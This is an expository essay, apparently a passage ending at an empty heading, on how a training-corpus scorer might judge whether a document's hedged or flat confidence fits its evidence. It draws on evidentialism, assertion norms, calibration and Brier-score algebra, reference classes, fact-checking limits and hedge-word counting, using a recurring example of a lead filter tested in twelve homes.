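# Judging whether a document's expressed confidence is warranted without knowing the truth

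## What does it mean for a document's confidence to be warranted?

A writer can state a claim flatly, soften it with "may" or "suggests", or strengthen it with "clearly" or "proves", and readers use this wording to judge how far they can rely on the claim. The confidence expressed is warranted when it fits the evidence the writer had. Philosophers have discussed this idea for centuries, and it now has a possible use in training language models. Developers choose training text partly with corpus scorers, which are classifiers or language models that rate every document in a training corpus on some property, such as educational value. A scorer could in principle also rate whether a document's confidence is warranted, but it usually lacks information about which claims are true.

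Two invented passages show what such a scorer would have to judge.

> Engineers fitted the new filter in twelve homes on one street. The results suggest that it may lower the amount of lead in tap water.

> Engineers fitted the new filter in twelve homes on one street. It lowers the amount of lead in tap water.

Both passages report the same test and make the same claim. Most readers would probably score the first higher, because twelve homes on one street are weak evidence for a claim about tap water in general. If the test had covered four thousand homes in thirty towns, they would prefer the second, because "suggest" and "may" would seem too cautious. But if the test covered only the twelve homes and engineers later established that the filter works everywhere, the second writer would have been right. Whether that should raise her score depends on which of two standards the scorer applies,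 and explaining them requires defining some terms first.

### Hedges, boosters, calibration and discrimination

Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty that a text's wording conveys about a claim, whatever the author privately believes. A hedge is wording that weakens the author's commitment to the claim, and a booster is wording that strengthens that commitment. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) sorts hedges into two groups. Attitudinal hedges report a weak attitude ("I think", "I suspect", "if I'm not mistaken"). Evidential hedges point to a kind of evidence people usually consider unreliable ("reportedly", "apparently", "perhaps"). Some qualifiers don't change the author's commitment. "Frankly", for example, only marks a statement as blunt.

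A word like "probably" can either hedge a claim or be part of it. Benton and van Elswyk give the example "Jane probably left the party". When this answers "Who left the party?", the speaker is claiming that Jane left, and "probably" weakens the claim; someone who knows that only Jack left can reply "That's false". When it answers "Who probably left the party?", the speaker is making a claim about probability and fully commits to it. Refuting that claim would require showing that Jane's leaving was improbable. A program that counts every "probably" as a hedge will therefore misclassify some confident statements about probability.

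Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that are true, measured over many claims. If a writer puts 80% on each of ten claims and eight prove true, her confidence matched the outcomes. If only five do, she was overconfident by thirty percentage points. But ten claims are too few to judge her calibration reliably. A writer whose 80% claims come true 80% of the time, independently of one another, would still see five or fewer out of ten come true about once in thirty tries. A single claim is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated, unless the writer gave it 0% or 100%.

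Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. The writer who put 80% on everything and got eight right shows no discrimination, since she gave her two false claims the same confidence as her true ones. Suppose a second writer gives the eight true claims 95% and the two false ones 60%. She separates true from false perfectly, but her calibration is worse because none of her 60% claims came true. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects both calibration and discrimination, is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. The first writer scores 0.16 and the second 0.074, so the second does better on this measure despite her worse calibration.

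### Evidence and outcomes as two standards

By the first standard, confidence is warranted when it fits the evidence the writer had at the time. This standard can be applied to a single claim, and later events don't change the result. The second standard, calibration, is how well confidence matched outcomes over many claims, so applying it requires finding out which claims were true. It is clearer to use "warranted" only for the first standard.

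The two come apart easily in single cases. Here are four writers who all state flatly that the filter lowers lead:

| | The filter works | The filter does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat claim fits the evidence** | She had results from four thousand homes in thirty towns. | She had the same results, but every meter shared a fault that nobody had reason to suspect. |
| **Flat claim outruns the evidence** | She had results from twelve homes on one street and happened to be right. | She had results from twelve homes on one street and was wrong. |

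The writer at the top right made a warranted claim that was false, while the writer at the bottom left made an unwarranted claim that was true. A scorer that learned the truth about the filter and rewarded only accuracy would rank the lucky writer above the careful one.

Over many claims, the standards often converge, because people who follow good evidence tend to be right about as often as they expect. But if a whole field relies on the same faulty meter, each of its papers can be warranted even though the papers as a group are badly calibrated. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without all being warranted. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated over the year, but her forecast doesn't fit her evidence on a morning when her radar shows a storm overhead.

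### Proportioning belief to evidence

David Hume gave the first standard its best-known form in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*: "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence." He saw that a belief could meet this standard and be false. Someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons justly, Hume wrote, but may still be mistaken. Hume also described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The reports were true, but the prince reasoned justly because he had experienced nothing like frost in his warm country.

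Hume also tried to say how much belief a body of evidence supports. He thought that a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. To find the exact force of the evidence, he would subtract the smaller number from the larger. This cannot be quite right, because it treats a hundred against fifty the same as fifty against none, even though a third of the observations in the first case point the other way. His principle that belief should be proportioned to the evidence is more defensible than his arithmetic, but anyone who grades documents by it still has to work out how much confidence a given set of results supports.

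The nineteenth-century writer W. K. Clifford turned the principle into a prohibition only, writing that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidentialism). The same entry quotes a graded version, in which the degree of belief in each proposition should match its degree of credibility. The graded version is more useful for judging prose, since most hedging falls between silence and flat assertion, where a writer can express too much or too little confidence.

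The modern statement comes from Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*. Under their principle, a doxastic attitude (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment) toward a claim is justified for someone at a given time exactly when it fits the evidence she has then.

If your evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment. The principle judges a belief by the evidence a person has at the time, not by whether it is true. A decades-old paper's confidence can therefore be warranted, whatever later studies found. Conversely, Feldman and Conee say that a person who believes something unsubstantiated in a reckless attempt to hit on a truth is not justified, even if the belief happens to be true.

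They also judge the belief separately from the believer. A paranoid man who cannot help thinking that people are spying on him deserves no blame, but his belief is still defective. A belief's usefulness doesn't affect whether it is justified either. In an example they take from John Heil, Sally has fairly good evidence that her husband is unfaithful, so her belief that he is unfaithful is justified even though she would be better off without it. By the same reasoning, a health official who words a finding more strongly than the evidence supports in order to get people vaccinated may do good, but is still overstating the finding.

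Hilary Kornblith raised an objection that matters for documents. He imagined a headstrong young physicist who presents a theory and is so taken with his own success that he doesn't hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith holds that the physicist's belief is now unjustified because his inquiry was irresponsible. Feldman and Conee answer that it depends on what he noticed. If he knows that a senior colleague is objecting, that fact is itself evidence against the theory. If he noticed nothing, his evidence and justification are unchanged, however poor his character.

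Suppose a review article omits trials that contradict its conclusion. On Feldman and Conee's view, its confidence can still be warranted if the author never came across those trials, but on Kornblith's view it is unwarranted if she should have looked for them. A corpus scorer can seldom tell whether she knew of the trials, because it has no record of what she read. Its designers might reasonably hold authors responsible for evidence that was easy to find, but they should recognize that this is a stricter standard than whether the confidence fits the evidence the authors had.

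### What a flat assertion requires

Feldman and Conee's principle is about what people believe, but a document contains only what they wrote. Philosophers who study assertion connect the two by asking what a person needs before she may state a claim outright. Timothy Williamson's answer is that she must know it. As Benton and van Elswyk explain his reasoning, anyone who does something that requires authority represents herself as having it. Knowledge is the authority that assertion requires, so a person who states a claim without hedging represents herself as knowing it and takes responsibility for its truth.

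The main support for the view that a flat statement requires knowledge comes from which sentences sound acceptable. "The filter works, I believe, but I don't know that it does" is fine. Without "I believe", "The filter works, but I don't know that it does" sounds close to contradictory. "The filter works, I believe; indeed, I know that it does" is also odd, because a listener wonders why the speaker hedged. Benton and van Elswyk conclude that hedges distance a speaker from knowledge, and that a flat statement therefore requires it. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk develops this into a general account in which a plain declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one.

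Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, sets a higher standard than knowledge, requiring epistemic certainty but letting what counts as certain vary with context. Jennifer Lackey sets a lower one. She requires that the claim be reasonable to believe on the speaker's evidence, even if the speaker does not believe it. A reporter who privately distrusts filters could then state flatly what good tests have shown. Sanford Goldberg requires knowledge by default, but lets the standard rise or fall with what speaker and audience can reasonably take each other to need, and with how good the information in the field is likely to be. On his view, a flat sentence in a football column may need less support than one on a medicine label. A few philosophers hold that one may sometimes assert a claim that is more likely false than true on one's evidence. Benton and van Elswyk think the debate has produced a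 strong case for knowledge as the standard, "if not consensus".

Williamson's and Lackey's rules differ on the top right cell of the table, the writer with four thousand homes and faulty meters. Under Williamson's rule, she should not have stated flatly that the filter works, because the claim was false and nobody can know something false. This holds even though she had no way to find out that it was false. A defender of the rule can add that she is blameless, as the paranoid man is, but she still broke it. Under Lackey's rule, she did nothing wrong. A scorer who does not know whether the filter works cannot check whether anyone knew that it did, so a standard that sets truth aside has to use Lackey's rule, at least for scoring. Williamson may still be right about what flat sentences convey to readers, and a scorer could accept that while grading by Lackey's rule.

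The disagreement also affects how much confidence a scorer should read into an unhedged sentence. If unhedged sentences express certainty, a strict scorer will find overconfidence on almost every page of ordinary prose, but most of those pages will pass if such sentences express only that the claim is reasonable to believe.

None of these rules specifies when a writer ought to speak plainly. They have the form "assert only if", so a writer who hedges everything never breaks them. Feldman and Conee's principle requires an attitude to fit the evidence, which makes suspending judgment a mistake when the evidence is good. Applied to wording, it counts against needless hedging as well as overclaiming. The odd-sounding sentence about believing and "indeed" knowing suggests the same, since a person who knows something but writes "may" misrepresents her position to readers. Van Elswyk, in *Hedged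 testimony*, argues that a hedge both changes which attitude a hearer may form in response and reduces the speaker's responsibility. A needless hedge protects the writer but leaves readers with less to go on than the evidence allowed.

Benton and van Elswyk ask whether a hedged assertion is an assertion at all or a different act, closer to guessing or conjecturing. Defenders of the knowledge rule have good reason to call it a different act. Otherwise, someone who says "the filter works, I guess" without knowing that it works would break the rule, even though they have claimed no more than a guess and done nothing wrong. Scorers therefore have to judge a hedged claim against the weaker position it expresses, and should not fault it for falling short of knowledge.

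### Corpus scorers and propella-1

According to *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), most developers who filter training text with a model have used the same method since 2024. A large language model gives each document in a sample a single score for educational value, a small classifier learns to imitate those scores, and the developers keep the documents that score above a threshold. Idahl and colleagues object that one number mixes several qualities together. A document can score well on educational value and still contain heavy commercial bias or outdated information. It could presumably also contain conclusions far stronger than its evidence, which is one reason to score confidence separately. Another reason is that a model trained on writers who match their confidence to their evidence might learn to do the same, though this would need to be tested.

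Propella-1 is a useful example of what current scorers measure because Idahl and colleagues published its full rubric of about 8,000 words. It is a family of three small language models that annotate documents on 18 properties in six categories: core content, document type, quality and value, audience and purpose, safety, and geographic relevance. The models handle 57 languages and are fast enough for real corpora. In one deployment, the team annotated about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours on 3,936 GPUs. The public release contains over three billion annotations.

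None of the 18 properties measures expressed confidence, hedging, or the fit between wording and evidence. Three come near it.

The rubric rates reasoning indicators from "none" to "analytical", with the top level for multi-step arguments that draw conclusions from evidence. It suggests counting words such as "because", "therefore" and "hence", and treats a mention of limitations as a sign of thinking. These criteria only show that reasoning is present, so a document could reach the top level by arguing in careful steps from evidence about twelve homes to a conclusion about every tap in the country.

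Commercial bias is more closely related to warranted confidence. Annotators look for promotional language and check whether the text mentions drawbacks and alternatives, so they should catch overstatement in a sales page. But the rubric lists academic papers as an example of text with no commercial influence, and researchers with nothing to sell can overstate results as badly as advertisers do.

Content quality covers writing, presentation and substantive value. Its "poor" level mentions "questionable information", which might include some reckless claims, but the definition doesn't require annotators to compare how strongly a sentence is worded with what supports it.

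The two passages about the filter would therefore get similar scores on all 18 properties. They share a topic, length and audience, and differ only in the words "suggest" and "may". Idahl and colleagues mention other systems that rate several qualities at once, including QuRating, which rates four, and DataMan, which rates fourteen. No published experiment appears to have scored a whole training corpus for warranted confidence.

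Warranted confidence would be easy to add to the format as a nineteenth property, since each property needs only a fixed list of values and clear criteria, but it would be harder to check. Idahl and colleagues tested their three models on 3,000 documents by measuring agreement with the labels of a larger model, Gemini-3-Pro. The best scored 0.779 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement. They acknowledge that such agreement can hide errors both models share, and that they have not yet tested whether filtering with the annotations improves a trained model. A person can settle a disagreement about length or the ratio of text to menus by looking at the page. The page may not be enough to settle one about warranted confidence, and agreement with the larger model doesn't show whether the filter works.

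## Why can't a scorer measure calibration from the text alone?

Calibration compares stated confidence with the share of claims that are true. A document supplies only the stated confidence, so a scorer cannot measure calibration from the text alone. The scorer can still compute an expected score from its own opinion of each claim, and which writers that score favours can be worked out algebraically.

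### From one claim to a set with known outcomes

Calibration is a property of a set of claims, which has to include several at each level of confidence. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the theory, calls the usual definition "meaningless when no forecast is ever repeated". A single document comes close to that case because it makes so few claims at each level. An article on tap water might make thirty claims at a dozen levels of confidence, with two or three at each, so a scorer would have to pool claims from many articles before the proportion of true claims at each level meant anything.

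Measuring calibration also requires knowing whether each of the pooled claims was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want developers to routinely report the calibration of language models. They argue that this would be easy because the standard metrics need only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each example, and most benchmarks already provide both. A web page has no answer key, so a scorer can't get the judgments of correctness from its text alone.

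A scorer can't measure calibration from the text alone because the same text could be written whether its claims are true or false. Suppose engineers install a lead filter in twelve homes, and imagine two worlds in which they get the same readings and write the same paragraph. In one, the filter works everywhere. In the other, the filter does nothing, but the city had just replaced the lead pipes on that street. A program that reads only the paragraph must return the same score in both worlds. It must also give a document with ten claims at 80% confidence the same score whether eight of the claims are true or only three, so the score doesn't measure calibration.

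The text is still evidence about whether the claim is true, because careful test reports are presumably more common when their claims are true. A language model acting as scorer can combine this evidence with what it learned about water filters in training to estimate a probability, q, that the claim is true. Without outcomes, the scorer can only use q in their place.

### The expected Brier score

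Suppose that someone has already turned the document's wording into a number, c, for the confidence it expresses in a claim. If the claim is true, the writer's Brier score is (1 − c)². If it is false, the score is c². The scorer gives these outcomes probabilities q and 1 − q, so the score it expects is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = c² − 2cq + q = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a writer expresses 0.9 confidence in a claim to which the scorer assigns a probability of 0.6, the expected score is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, where lower is better.

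The 0.24 is q(1 − q), which reflects how unsure the scorer is. It doesn't contain c, so the writer can't change it. Her choice of words affects only the 0.09, the squared distance between her confidence and the scorer's opinion. She does best by expressing exactly the confidence the scorer already has.

The part of the expected penalty that a writer cannot change still matters when a scorer compares documents on different subjects. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that average scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, unless one makes assumptions about how the events are related. A perfect forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 on an event with probability 0.5, but only 0.09 on one with probability 0.1. A corpus scorer that used the whole expected penalty would therefore mark down honest writing about open questions.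 A writer who says 0.5 when the true probability q is 0.5 would get 0.25, while a writer who says 0.7 when q is 0.95 would get 0.11, despite being off by 25 percentage points. Using only the squared distance between the stated probability and q gives them 0 and 0.06, which ranks them correctly.

The distance measures warranted confidence only if q is the probability that the writer's own evidence supported. A paper from 1990 might have put 80% on a hypothesis for good reasons, only for later experiments to refute it. A scorer that has read those experiments might set q at 0.02, which makes the distance 0.61 out of a maximum of 1, even though the author made no mistake by Feldman and Conee's standard.

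### When the scorer's probability is wrong

Let p be the probability that the best available evidence supports, and let the scorer's probability be q = p + e, where e is its error. The whole expression equals c² + q(1 − 2c), so an error of e shifts the score by e(1 − 2c). If the errors average zero and are unrelated to c, these shifts cancel over many claims. If the scorer uses only the distance, the errors don't fully cancel, because squaring turns errors in either direction into penalties. The average distance then rises by the variance of e, but this adds the same constant to everyone's score, so the ranking doesn't change.

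Witkowski and colleagues prove a related result about scoring forecasters against an estimated probability before the event happens. With the quadratic rule, reporting the true probability is the uniquely best policy exactly when the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true probability even if it is wrong on particular occasions.

That reassurance concerns averages, but a document may rest on one central claim. At c = 0.9, an error of 0.2 on that claim moves the full score by 0.16, more than enough to reverse the ranking of two documents. The size of the errors may also vary by subject. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on common medical questions and 0.3 on the fishing law of a small country, the distance rises on average by 0.01 for the medical pages and 0.09 for the legal ones, even if the writers are equally careful. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems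 and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes a similar problem with checking forecasts against noisy measurements, where even a sound scoring rule can rank the forecasts wrongly if the noise differs from one to another.

Systematic error is worse, because it can misrank documents no matter how many claims the scorer averages over. Suppose the evidence supports 0.8, one writer says 0.85 and another says 0.65. Their squared distances from 0.8 are 0.0025 and 0.0225, so the first writer should score much better. If the scorer is too sceptical and estimates 0.7, the two distances swap. A scorer with the same bias across a whole field will favour timid writers if it is too sceptical and bold ones if it is too credulous. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to correct for errors in a substitute for the truth, but the correction requires knowing the substitute's error rates.

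A scorer's errors can also depend on the document's wording. Suppose that confident prose pulls a language model's estimate halfway toward the writer's. If a writer says 0.9 where the evidence supports 0.4, the distance should be 0.25. But the model's estimate moves from 0.4 to 0.65, which reduces the distance to 0.06. In general, when the errors average zero, the average full score changes by minus twice the covariance of e and c (a measure of how much the two rise and fall together). A scorer that is swayed by confident writing will therefore be too lenient toward it.

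### An expert with private evidence

The relation is reversed whenever the writer knows more than the scorer, whose estimates then tend to be too low where the writer is confident and too high where she is doubtful. Suppose an engineer has spent years with unpublished test records. The records support a probability of 0.9 for half of the claims she writes about and 0.3 for the other half. She states these probabilities without showing the records. The scorer cannot tell the two halves apart and gives every claim 0.6. An uninformed writer also gives each of these claims 0.6.

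| | Average Brier score the scorer expects | Average Brier score on the engineer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer (0.9 or 0.3)** | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| **Uninformed writer (0.6)** | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The scorer ranks the uninformed writer first, although the engineer is a much better guide. Yet the scorer is calibrated, since 60 per cent of the claims are true, as it predicts. Its error is −0.3 where the engineer says 0.9 and +0.3 where she says 0.3, so the errors average zero but their covariance with her confidence is −0.09. Multiplying that covariance by −2 gives 0.18, the whole gap between 0.15 and 0.33.

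A third writer knows nothing and picks 0.9 or 0.3 for each claim by tossing a coin. The scorer expects 0.33 from him too, and in his case that is correct. If he happens to write the same sentences as the engineer, no scorer can distinguish the two writers by the text alone. If the engineer published her records, the scorer could use them to raise or lower q for each claim. But many trustworthy documents don't include such records. A physician's handbook or a mechanic's forum post states what the writer has learned from long experience without describing that experience.

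A scorer that doesn't know the outcomes can sometimes detect miscalibration across a set of claims by comparing them with forecasts it assumes are calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one predictor gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling on half of the occasions and 70% on the other half, while a reference predictor always gives 50%. The first predictor is calibrated only if the investment doubles 40% of the time overall, and the reference only if it doubles 50% of the time, so they cannot both be calibrated. If the reference is assumed to be calibrated, the other predictor must be miscalibrated, and the paper shows how to adjust its forecasts with a guaranteed improvement. Such a guarantee is available only when the two sets of forecasts conflict in this way. In experiments on multiple-choice questions with three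 families of language models, Kong and colleagues used each original model as the reference for its more accurate but overconfident fine-tuned version, and cut the calibration error by more than 40%.

This test is fairer to the engineer than the distance is. Her 0.9s and 0.3s average 0.6, which agrees with the scorer, so she passes. But the coin-tosser also passes. The test can catch a writer whose confidence is too high across the board, but only if the scorer is calibrated on those claims, and checking that requires knowing the outcomes.

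### The reference-class problem

A natural way to obtain q is to look up how often similar claims hold up, but the result depends on which claims the scorer counts as similar. The claim about the filter could be classed as a claim from a test on fewer than twenty sites, a claim by engineers about their own product, or a claim that a carbon filter removes a metal. Suppose that 25% of claims in the first class hold up, 40% in the second and 90% in the third. A writer who says 0.9 then gets a distance of 0.42, 0.25 or 0, depending on which class the scorer chooses.

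Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects versions of all the main accounts of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, though people often see it as a problem only for accounts that define probability as frequency. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on some description. The claim then has no single probability, but one as a claim based on a small test, another as a claim about the writer's own product, and so on. He concedes that this leaves open which description to act on. Choosing a narrower class doesn't settle that, because narrower classes have fewer members with known outcomes, and the narrowest contains only the claim itself.

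Even when every outcome is known, calibration depends on the choice of class. Foster and Vohra describe weather that repeats two dry days and then two wet ones, with a forecaster who always says 50%. She is calibrated over all days, over the odd-numbered days and over the even-numbered days. But it always rains on days that follow two dry ones, so her 50% is badly wrong for those days. A writer can likewise be calibrated over her whole output but overconfident on every claim about drugs.

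Roth and Tolbert (2025) are more hopeful in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They distinguish finding one claim's probability from making many predictions at once, and argue that scale helps to mitigate the problem in the second case. That is plausible when outcomes are known. If two ways of classifying claims imply different probabilities for a large group, the group's outcomes will usually fit one better. A corpus contains enough claims for this comparison but is missing most of their outcomes.

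### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

Even if a scorer knew every outcome, calibration alone would not show how informative the forecasts were. A forecaster who announces the same average chance of rain every morning can be perfectly calibrated, as the previous section noted. The Brier score also accounts for how informative her forecasts are. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) sets out how it divides into a calibration part and a refinement part, with lower scores better for both. Refinement measures how well the forecasts sort outcomes into informative groups. In a place where dry and wet days alternate, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement. A forecaster who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day scores 0.01 for calibration and 0 for refinement.

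The constant forecaster needs to know the climate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game in which an adversary chooses the outcomes and the forecaster chooses the probabilities. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can keep her miscalibrated by choosing a dry day whenever she gives a 50% or higher chance of rain and a wet day whenever she gives a lower one. If she may pick her forecasts partly at random, she can bring her calibration error as close to zero as she likes over a long enough run, whatever the adversary does.

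The simplest proof, given in Foster and Vohra's later survey, uses the minimax theorem from game theory. If Nature had to announce its strategy in advance, including any probabilities it uses, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain for each day, round it to, say, the nearest tenth, and be calibrated to within the rounding. She therefore has a good reply to every announced strategy. By the minimax theorem, she must also have a single randomised strategy that does well on average against all of them without hearing Nature's strategy first. It uses only past forecasts and outcomes, which, as *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) points out, may contain no information about the next outcome. The total error over T forecasts grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so the bound on the average error per forecast halves each time T grows eightfold. Mathematicians are still trying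 to lower the exponent, most recently in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026).

Alvaro Sandroni later generalised the result to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass it too. Foster and Vohra note that this may be infeasible in practice. They cite a simple test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably no efficient method can do.

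Unlike forecasters who make repeated predictions, writers of ordinary documents seldom learn the outcome of one claim before making the next. They can still be roughly calibrated without being able to tell which claims are true. In a field where six claims in ten hold up, a writer who knows only that figure can attach "probably" to every claim and be roughly calibrated. A scorer that rewarded only calibration would rank this writer above an expert who was overconfident by a few percentage points. Foster and Vohra recommend scoring rules such as the Brier score for comparing two forecasters, but note that no such rule can certify one forecaster in isolation.

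### Fact-checking the claims

The scorer can find some of the missing outcomes by checking the claims. When a claim is specific and a reliable public source covers it (a date, a quantity, who said what), checking moves q close to 0 or 1, and the distance becomes nearly the actual Brier score. A page that uses "clearly" for a wrong date then loses marks, as it should. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% for automated retrieval that looks up how forecasting questions turned out. At that rate, a writer who was rightly certain would lose only 0.01 to 0.05 on average.

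Automated checkers begin by discarding much of the text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system that drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims mixed sentences to their verifiable part. It also drops any sentence whose ambiguity the context cannot resolve. The instructions in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) classify speculation about the future as unverifiable unless it states a condition. Those in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude pure conclusions and speculation that the text doesn't attribute to anyone, but treat "X predicts Y" as a fact about what X said. Under that rule, "The minister predicts that lead levels will halve" would pass verification if she said it, however weak her grounds.

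These rules make sense for catching false statements, but they remove sentences needed for judging confidence, because hedges cluster around conclusions, interpretations and predictions. A checker that followed them would keep the sentence about twelve homes from the two passages about the filter, and would probably drop "The results suggest that it may lower the amount of lead". It might keep the flat version, "It lowers the amount of lead in tap water", but if the filter is new, no source will show whether that is true.

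Checking what remains is also hard. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale. Agreement with PolitiFact was measured by macro F1, which weights all six ratings equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Standard models using only what they had learned in training scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions built to reason at length did little better, and those that improved gained 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but it lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models.

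The best model reached 0.90 when it could consult summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the figure mostly shows that models can find and copy an answer that a person has already worked out. The search results have a similar weakness, since the GPT models linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim in 44% to 59% of their responses. Newer models may well do better, and a six-point scale is harder than true or false, but most claims in a training corpus have no professional fact-check for a search engine to find.

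The claims a scorer can check are also unrepresentative of the rest. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates news answers written by AI systems, found so many more supported claims than unsupported ones that its test set had to include extra unsupported claims to reach 20%. A writer who states names and dates without hedging will look well calibrated on them, since nearly all will be right. But a scorer can infer little from this about how well calibrated she is on her main thesis, where she had to weigh evidence and could easily have claimed too much.

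Even a correct verdict shows only whether the claim is true, so a scorer that relied on it would still rank the lucky writer with twelve homes above the careful one. Such luck should even out over enough claims, but this requires a long record for each writer or kind of document. To judge a single page, the scorer has to look at the evidence the writer had.

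## How is the confidence a document expresses measured?

Computing (c − q)², the distance between a writer's confidence c and the scorer's probability q, requires a number for c, which writers seldom give. Researchers have tried to estimate c from the wording by counting words, by training classifiers on human ratings and, most recently, by asking language models how sure a sentence sounds.

### Word lists

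The simplest method counts hedges and boosters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, publish a recent list with its matching rules. They built it to measure how tentatively language models explain their verdicts on moral dilemmas from Reddit, so it was never meant for web documents. It has twelve hedges (seem, appear, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain) and seven boosters (clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely). The score is

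100 × (boosters − hedges) / words.

The program matches whole words, so it doesn't also count "maybe" as "may", but it does match "seems" to "seem". It ignores a marker if any of the three words before it is "not", "no", "never" or a similar word, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. It skips texts of fewer than twenty words.

The cautious passage about the water filter has 25 words and one listed hedge, "may", so it scores −4. The flat passage scores 0. But a third version, "The results suggest that it lowers the amount of lead in tap water", would also score 0, because "suggest" isn't on the list.

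A longer list isn't necessarily better. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but read 200 uses of these words and found no true hedges. Most were in model-generated statements that somebody's reaction was reasonable. Anyone applying the list to another kind of text would have to repeat such checks. The program ignores capital letters, so it would count "May" in "in May 2019" as a hedge. Its negation rule would also discard the booster "clearly" in "not only clearly effective but cheap".

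Counts like these work better for comparing large groups of texts than for judging a single one. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the dilemmas rewritten in the third person, the models' explanations became more assertive by 0.082 on this scale, a difference of about one marker per 1,200 words. An average over thousands of explanations can reveal a shift that small, but one extra "may" could hide it in a single article.

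### Trained detectors and kinds of certainty

In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition, research teams trained programs to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. In a second part, the programs had to mark which words each hedge covers. For example, in "The filter, which may cost forty dollars, lowers lead", the hedge applies only to the price. These detectors are now mostly of historical interest, partly because they sorted sentences into certain and uncertain without measuring how uncertain they were.

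Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, directly measured how certain scientific findings sound. Trained annotators rated findings from news stories and abstracts on a six-point scale. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The number of hedges in a finding correlated with its rating at only 0.55, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings. One of their examples clearly expresses uncertainty without any listed hedge: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship".

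Annotators also marked which of six aspects of a finding the wording presented as certain or uncertain. The sentences about the filter that illustrate them here are invented.

| Aspect | Wording that is uncertain in this respect |
|---|---|
| **Probability** | The filter possibly lowers lead. |
| **Extent** | The filter lowers lead moderately. |
| **Number** | Engineers tested approximately 250 homes. |
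| **Framing** | We suspect that the filter lowers lead. |
| **Condition** | The filter could lower lead if engineers can stop it clogging. |
| **Suggestion** | Residents probably need to fit one. |

The overall rating was much lower when the uncertainty was about probability or suggestion, but differed little when it was about number or extent. A scorer that treats "approximately" and "possibly" as equal hedges will therefore overestimate the doubt expressed in a paper that only rounds its figures.

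Pei and Jurgens then trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.63 on the whole test set and 0.57 on a random sample of findings. A simple model that used every word in the sentence reached 0.55 and 0.44. A model that used only the frequencies of listed hedge words did no better than chance on either set.

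Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) still used the estimator in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, applying it to paragraphs by 18 language models as a sign of overclaiming. They note that a writer can overclaim in scope or exclusivity as well as in certainty, that the estimator captures only certainty, and that nobody has fully validated it for this purpose. Both passages about the filter, for example, widen the scope from twelve homes to "tap water" in general, and adding "may" makes that claim more tentative but no narrower.

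### From words to probabilities

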